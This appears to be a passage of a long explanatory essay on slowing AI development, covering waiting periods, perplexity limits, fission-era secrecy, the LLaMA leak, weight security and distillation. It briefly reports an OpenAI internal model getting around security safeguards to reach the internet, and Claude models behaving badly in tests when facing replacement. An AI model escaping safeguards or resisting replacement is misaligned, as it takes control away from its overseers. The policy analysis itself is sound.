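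These figures are fairly close to the result of a proper simulation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They attribute the modest effect mainly to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The simple formula comes this close partly by luck, since both the six generations and the 50 per cent are guesses. But it explains why the delay can be longer than a single wait and still much shorter than all the waits combined.

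Lifland's estimates for earlier milestones are consistent with theirs:

| Measure | What it delays | Median or modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining pause | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
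| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Later milestones are delayed longer because more models have had to wait by then. A single wait would cause much less delay. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. His estimates for the 14-day rule assume that it stays in force throughout takeoff. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. The medians also come from wide ranges of possible outcomes. All the figures in the table depend on one group's model, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation.

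In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. In their results the 60-day rule delays superintelligence by 2.1 times the length of the wait, compared with 2.6 times for the 14-day rule. At a ratio of 2.1, one extra year would require a wait of almost six months, and the wait would probably have to be even longer because the ratio would probably keep falling. Amodei's proposal lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially, but a company that could not use its best model for half a year would have a strong motive to cheat.

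### Limiting how well a model predicts

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had already postponed some training in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time and accompany shared safety standards.

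Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as one way to set such limits. Perplexity, the same measure that Gokaslan and Cohen used to compare their replica with GPT-2, is calculated from the probability *p* that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. Over *N* pieces it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems.

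A perplexity limit is attractive because perplexity is a number, whereas a company's claim that its model is safe depends on judgement. But companies can manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model trained never to produce the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it would pass any limit. An inspector would notice this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices, such as a new way of splitting text into pieces. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

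Pachocki himself pointed out that perplexity doesn't measure progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the limit.

A perplexity limit would stop companies from training better predictors, but not from developing better training methods, which somebody could leak or steal. If a company later broke the agreement, or the signatories relaxed it, those methods would let models catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still favour the proposal without that addition, because the delay comes first and the catching up may never happen if the limits last or developers lift them gradually.

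### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei wants AI development to go more slowly, but in his November essay he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In a mostly critical review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses Amodei's answer to those who fear that China will catch up, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

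The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that this would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and that American negotiators should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. In July, the group had already published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

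The two sides largely agree about the size of America's lead over China but disagree about how much time safety takes. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and Lifland says it is far short of the many years he thinks a safe transition needs. If a few months of extra care are enough, America can slow down by itself and stay ahead, but if safety takes many years, the lead is too short and a deal with China becomes necessary, however unlikely it looks.

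The year or two Amodei hoped for in September is also longer than the lead he describes, which makes his position harder to defend. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen the gap with export controls or persuade China to slow down too. But an immediate pause would use up the lead while the negotiators talk, and a year of failed talks could leave the two countries level. Lifland can reply that a lead of several months would not be enough anyway if safety takes many years.

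Anthropic's domestic competitors are even closer behind. If only Anthropic follows the 14-day rule and a competitor is less than 37 days behind, the world gains less than 37 days. Häggström still wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended carrying on. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance when someone else does.

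His numbers are illustrative, but they make it possible to say what would change the answer. Suppose that a general stop would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and that Anthropic's example would bring one about with probability *q*. Stopping alone is then the better choice if

$$0.95q + 0.60(1-q) > 0.80,$$

which requires *q* to be above about 57 per cent. A lower opinion of Anthropic's own chances would bring this figure down. At 65 per cent instead of 80, *q* would need to be only about 14 per cent. There is little evidence so far about how strongly one company's restraint affects another's. OpenAI's delay in September came before Anthropic's, and it followed a security failure of its own.

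## Fission research, 1939 to 1945: stopping a technology by secrecy

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his competitors to join him in withholding results that might lead to an atomic bomb. Most of them agreed within weeks, but the plan failed because one refused.

Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron, an uncharged particle, would hit the nucleus of an atom and set free more neutrons, which would hit other nuclei. If each reaction causes *k* more on average, then the *n*th round has

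$$k^{n}$$

reactions. With *k* = 2, the eightieth round has about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> of them, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. According to Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in a few friendly countries. The leading British physicists thought his reaction unworkable and suspected that he was after money.

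In January 1939 news reached New York that German chemists had found fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. Szilard, who was living there without a job, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI, where researchers who build AI think it conservative to expect slow progress and those who worry about safety think it conservative to expect fast progress.

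### One laboratory says no

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he rightly suspected of working on fission. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments" and promised to cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

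Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. They and their colleagues sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi in favour of delaying publication, and Fermi then asked the journal to hold the papers. Ord admires the vote as a defence against the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several groups can publish, the least worried group decides for all of them, unless they agree to follow the majority. The Brown students who published their copy of GPT-2 had made no such agreement.

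Szilard's friends then proposed a scheme to the physicists in Paris that would protect scientists' credit for their discoveries. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it could work but cooperated.

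The French refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. They believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and needed the prestige to raise money for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that makes a practical bomb possible. They also thought the scheme was a private venture by two refugees. And a news release had wrongly suggested that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the French result, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

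In a letter to Szilard later that month, Joliot-Curie accepted the idea of a secrecy agreement but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. He was right about the difficulty, but his own laboratory was the main one that had not joined.

On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, physicists in Germany had written to the education ministry and the war office, and a British physicist had decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort to keep the research secret came "within an inch of success". But success might have delayed others only briefly. Ord notes that once fission was known, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. German physicists would almost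 certainly have thought of it soon too.

### The journals go quiet

Scientists in the United States kept publishing fission research for another year, even after war broke out in Europe. A government committee on uranium left censorship to the scientists. Szilard first withheld his own February 1940 paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

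In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Chemists could separate plutonium from uranium far more easily than they could separate uranium-235, so Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a report from Berkeley on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, because the Berkeley authors had not seen the connection with bombs.

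Protests over that report helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organise a more reliable system. He wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks, it controlled all American publication on fission, with no law or government official involved. APS News (2024) reports that the *Physical Review* published many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium.

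The scheme was much like the one that had failed the year before. But France was now falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. An agreement among American journals was also easier to reach than one that needed the consent of physicists in Paris.

### What the graphite secret was worth

The most famous withheld result concerned graphite, a form of carbon. Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction only if a material called a moderator slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite and heavy water, made with a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but the head of their group sided with Szilard.

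In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. *Piles of piles* (2020) follows the traditional account that Bothe's error forced this choice. Weart, reasoning from the same account, thought that publishing Fermi's number might have changed the course of the war.

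Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute most of this. They reconstructed the experiments from wartime reports and checked them with modern simulations. Physicists express neutron absorption as an area, here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a small one. The modern value for pure carbon in these conditions is about 3.2. Bothe reported 7.5, close to the limit of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated for a working reactor. Part of his error came from an outdated figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. The rest came from his graphite, which contained boron, a strong neutron absorber. Bothe had burned a sample to measure the impurities in the ash, but much of the boron escaped in the process. Fermi's team encountered the same puzzle that month.

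A few months later another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Park and colleagues think this was reasonable, because good graphite is made from very pure petroleum coke, and Germany was short of every kind of coke, which its steelworks needed. Even with coke from an exceptionally pure source in Pennsylvania, the Americans' test reactor reached a *k* of only 0.995 in May 1942, just short of the 1 needed for a lasting reaction. The US government then gave graphite the highest wartime priority, and the first reactor to sustain a reaction ran in December.

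Fermi's secret number was 3.0 millibarns. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, had predicted the same figure in 1939. If Fermi had published it, the Germans would have learned that Heisenberg was right and that something was wrong with Bothe's sample. They might then have looked for boron at once, but Hanle found it within a few months anyway, and they would still have needed the coke.

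Ord reports that Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, where German physicists could have read them but apparently didn't notice. The Soviets themselves gained little from the measurements because they assumed that uranium and graphite had to be mixed evenly. A reactor built that way needs enriched uranium, which they did not have.

Secrecy about plutonium delayed some countries more than others. According to Ord's dates, American physicists had the idea in May 1940, German physicists worked it out in July, and the British reached it in early 1941. Soviet physicists learned of it only in March 1943, from spies. Turner's silence therefore delayed Germany by about two months and the Soviet Union by perhaps almost three years. The Soviet estimate overstates the effect of secrecy, because the neptunium paper had been in print since June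 1940 and the Soviets overlooked it until the spies' reports led them back to it.

### What the silence gave away

Soviet physicists were better at noticing that publications were missing. In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron, and reported it in the *Physical Review*. No American replied. Flyorov inferred from the silence in the journals that the Americans had a secret project. JF Ptak Science Books quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that America was working on a bomb. The names of well-known physicists and chemists had also begun to disappear from the journals.

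The censorship was conspicuous. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* was coming out once a month instead of twice. The US government made a similar slip at the end of the war, when it published an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can stop it, but the second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the omission that the subject was important.

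Spies supplied the details. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak, and about 500,000 passed through it overall. Most did not know what they were making. *Loose Talk* (Steven Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent knew the goal before Hiroshima. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak and 5,000 overall. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted everyone to know only what their own job required, but Oppenheimer, its scientific director, insisted that his senior scientists talk freely because the work would suffer otherwise.

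Ord lists seven key spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, passed on a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, the 1941 British study that found a bomb feasible. The British had also sent the report to Washington, where the head of the uranium committee filed it without showing it to his scientists. So the Soviets had the summary at about the same time as the American physicists had the report meant for them, and possibly earlier.

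Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so without spies it might have come in 1950 or 1951. Ord concludes that even a project as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. Plutonium took longer to leak if one counts from Turner's paper, but about two years from early 1941, when chemists at Berkeley first isolated it. Ord argues that an AI developer therefore can't plan to build a powerful system first and then use its lead to make the system safe, because the lead may be gone by then.

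The most valuable secret may have been that a bomb was possible. Governments hesitated to spend enormous sums on something that might not work, and Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its programme in 1942 had it known about the American one. Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb was possible, and the Soviets immediately expanded their programme again. AI companies reveal the same kind of secret whenever they demonstrate a new ability. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 but announced what the model could do, and so told competitors that the ability was within reach.

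Ignorance of a rival's progress can also speed up a race. American scientists knew so little about the German programme that in 1943 some of them feared Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and they began working out how to make such weapons themselves. Some scientists who had joined the bomb project because they feared a German bomb might have left if they had known that Germany had given its own programme a low priority in 1942.

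### How much do secret methods matter in AI?

German physicists knew a good deal about graphite but could not get enough of it in pure form. Computing power might be a similar obstacle in AI. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from computing power and how much from its developer's secret methods.

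They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c+\delta+\nu+\varepsilon.$$

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing, and *c* is the compute. The term *δ* depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The term *ν* depends on the developer and captures its own methods, or secret sauce. Whatever is particular to a single model ends up in *ε*. Any of these effects can be converted into the extra compute that would have the same result. For shared progress the factor is

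$$M=10^{\delta/\beta_c}=10^{0.692/0.789}\approx 7.5,$$

so a developer at the start of the period needed 7.5 times as much compute as one at the end to get the same score.

Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The table breaks down two changes over the period. The middle column compares the best model near the beginning, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best near the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The right-hand column follows the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent. All figures are rounded changes in the left side of the equation.

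| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Methods mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the typical small developer.

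The 8,000 figure is for a score of 15 per cent, which is low compared with GPT-4.5's 84.6, and nothing suggests that the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell as fast. The figure may also overstate the saving. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the major developers' series, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only that training. A team rebuilding such a model would also have to train the larger one, unless it had somebody else's weights.

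The study leaves out reasoning models, which do extra computation before answering, because data on that computation were not available. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, compute became less important at the frontier but was still the most important factor. They relied mainly on one test, with a mathematics test as a check, and their compute figures for the large closed models are estimates by outsiders. Their data end in March 2025, before much of the recent progress from training after pretraining.

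The estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. The coefficients imply that OpenAI's methods are about ten times as efficient as those of small developers, and Anthropic's about nine times, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The equation may also attribute the effect of some secrets to compute. For example, if only a few companies know how to keep a very large training run from failing, the benefit of that knowledge is counted as compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some methods help large runs far more than small ones, whereas this equation assigns each method the same value at every size.

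Still, the main result fits the graphite story. Suppose that a leader's secret methods are worth a factor *M* in compute, and that a rival's compute grows by a factor *g* each year. The rival makes up the difference in

$$t=\frac{\ln M}{\ln g}\text{ years}.$$

If not knowing a developer's secret methods puts a rival at a tenfold disadvantage, the rival can make up for it in about two years by tripling its compute every year. A rival that cannot get more chips has to discover the methods or steal them. Secrecy therefore works best against people who are short of compute, and the methods most worth hiding from them are those that make small models good. Secrecy helps a company less if it is mainly worried about another large company, and anyone who steals the finished weights doesn't need the methods.

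American officials faced a similar choice after the war. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed controlling uranium and letting knowledge of fission spread, since thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide than a formula. Congress chose to guard the knowledge instead, and passed the Atomic Energy Act that year.

The comparison with fission has limits. In 1940 a few physicists could hide an important discovery by holding back a single paper. A modern training recipe contains many small improvements, and the people who know them change employers. AI companies also sell their work, so customers and competitors can study what it does. Most physicists accepted censorship only when a world war was under way.

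Secrecy can also protect a dangerous project from the people who might stop it. Shapin writes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it from American politicians partly because they feared losing its funding. Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told about the bomb. Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use it, learned of it only when he became president in April 1945, less than four months before Hiroshima. An AI company that hides its strongest model to keep its methods from rivals also hides it from regulators and the public, who can't object to a model they don't know about. Inspectors might still find the data centre, but they would also need to know what the company was training there.

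## LLaMA: model weights that leaked and could not be recalled

During the Second World War, Gregory Breit's committee sent sensitive papers on fission to a few researchers and kept them from everyone else. Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried a similar arrangement with its language model LLaMA in 2023, but the model's weights leaked after a week.

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, it did better than GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, on all 20 tasks in a comparison. On 24 February Meta offered the weights to researchers who requested them and agreed not to use them commercially. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved requests case by case and described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research.

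On 3 March somebody posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the project. Others put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Such requests can make a website remove its copy, but they don't remove the copies on people's own computers. By 4 March one user had the smallest version running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, as gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows.

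### A $600 assistant and a laptop

The original LLaMA could only continue a text. In mid-March, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They used one of OpenAI's models to generate 52,000 sample instructions and answers for less than $500. Training LLaMA on these took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Stanford soon took its public demonstration offline, but it had already published the data and the code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

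A few days before Alpaca, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a MacBook. The program rounded each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrank the smallest LLaMA model from about 13 GB to about 4 GB, and the model still worked reasonably well. Meta had needed 2,048 chips for about three weeks to train the largest one.

In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Meta could tighten its rules for the next model, but it could not recall the leaked weights. In July it loosened the rules instead and published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. Zuckerberg later argued that open models kept Meta from depending on a competitor's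 closed system and were safer because more people could examine them.

If Meta would have published Llama 2 anyway, the leak gave the public a model of this kind only about four and a half months early. But the leak may have influenced Meta's decision to publish, since it showed how much outsiders would do with its models without pay. The immediate danger was probably small. SemiAnalysis gives even the largest Llama 2 a combined benchmark score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI was already selling. A spammer could use the leaked model to avoid OpenAI's rules, but the output would be somewhat worse.

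### The file is the finished product

Someone who steals a model's weights has the trained model itself, whereas someone who steals a machine's blueprint still has to build the machine, which takes materials, tools and often skills that the blueprint leaves out. Everyone who downloaded LLaMA had exactly the weights that Meta had trained, but the Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 ended up with different weights from the original.

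Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the owner. A company might notice an unusual transfer from its own servers, but it can't detect a stranger making another copy at home.

The chips to run the model are harder to come by. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and those of its successor in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, 400 times as many as the LLaMA that ran on a laptop. At 4 bits per weight and 8 bits per byte, the file should take up

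$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}\times4}{8}=1.4\times10^{12}\text{ bytes},$$

or 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, or about 4.5 bits per weight, because the format has to store some extra numbers for scaling. Spheron, another cloud company, gives the same size for K3.1 Pro. Either model fits on a two-terabyte drive that a person could carry in a pocket.

Running the model takes much more equipment. It uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each piece of text, but it uses different ones for the next piece, so all the weights normally have to be in the chips' memory. Dividing 1.56 terabytes by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips. In practice it takes more, partly because the text being processed needs memory too.

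| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Minimum to hold the file | Number in an actual set-up | Source for the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 | Hyperstack |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | Spheron |

Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. A small company or a criminal gang could pay that, whereas training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But one set-up can handle only a limited number of requests at a time. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide for a popular program that runs models, recommends several machines for heavy traffic. Running thousands of AI agents at once would require something closer to a data centre, which is harder to pay for and to hide.

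### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. On an index that combines many capability tests, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with its estimate of about three in October 2025. The lag in hacking is longer. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had put the hacking lag at four to seven months that summer.

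These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If the internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as their employees told Axios, open models are further behind the best existing AI than the index suggests.

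Still, the lag is short enough to matter for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. Six to seven months from April 2026 is October or November. That doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos, but Epoch also tested whether the model could exploit security fixes. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can exploit it until users install the fix. GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

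### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the American research institute RAND, provides the standard scale for the security of closed models. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises its five levels. A developer at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professionals who make a moderate effort. Level 3 is enough to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

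OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Financial Times report of 4 December, as relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report as placing them below level 3. Either way, a determined government could probably steal their weights.

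In April 2026, Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But some defenses a company needs against governments, such as secure buildings and a trustworthy hardware supply, would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

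Limits on outgoing traffic turn the size of the file into a defence. A file of *S* bytes takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}\text{ seconds}$$

to leave through a connection that carries *r* bits per second. For 1.56 terabytes, this is about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but 145 days at one megabit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to get from level 3 to level 4 on this principle, by making a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. The company then has time to notice.

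As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a model's weights. LLaMA was a leak rather than a theft, because Meta itself had given the files to outsiders. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a government that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Glasswing began. The group reportedly did not take the model's weights. A company can end that kind of access as soon as it finds out, but Anthropic could not have recalled the weights if the group had copied them.

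Methods are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few well-protected servers, but RAND points out that the methods behind them are also in documents, conversations and people's heads, and that someone may learn one from a glimpse of a screen.

### Learning from a model's answers

Stanford's researchers trained Alpaca on examples written by an OpenAI model whose weights they never had. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it too.

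In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. In September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies said Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

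Fable is the public counterpart of Mythos. If the agencies are right, a competitor used distillation to help build a model that anyone can download, even though Anthropic kept the weights of both Fable and Mythos. Safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation, because the competitor has no need to copy them. But distillation copies much less of a model than stealing its weights would. The competitor gets only what appears in the answers it collects, and it needs a capable model of its own to train on them.

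Developers can also make distillation harder. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut data collection by 90 to 99 per cent. However, Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that competitors can instead buy other people's conversations with a model, which is difficult to prevent. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

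How much competitors gain from distillation matters to the case for slowing down, because a common objection is that they would soon overtake any leader that stopped. If they depend heavily on the leaders' answers, they will slow down too once there are no better answers to collect. So the American agencies' account, taken at face value, weakens the argument that China would simply carry on. But the accusers have an interest in making the dependence look large, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how good Kimi K3 would have been without them.

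### Copies kept on purpose

A company can still erase a model whose weights have never left its servers. But in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released, and of every later model it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic said that some users are attached to older models, that researchers may want to study them, and that it takes seriously the possibility that the models have interests that matter morally. It also said that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that promising to preserve them might make this less likely.

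Such an archive normally becomes less dangerous with age, because a thief has little use for a two-year-old model when better ones are free to download. But if a successful halt kept anyone from training better models, the last ones from before the halt would remain the most capable in the world, and the archive would need guarding against governments for as long as the halt lasted.

### What it would take to erase every copy

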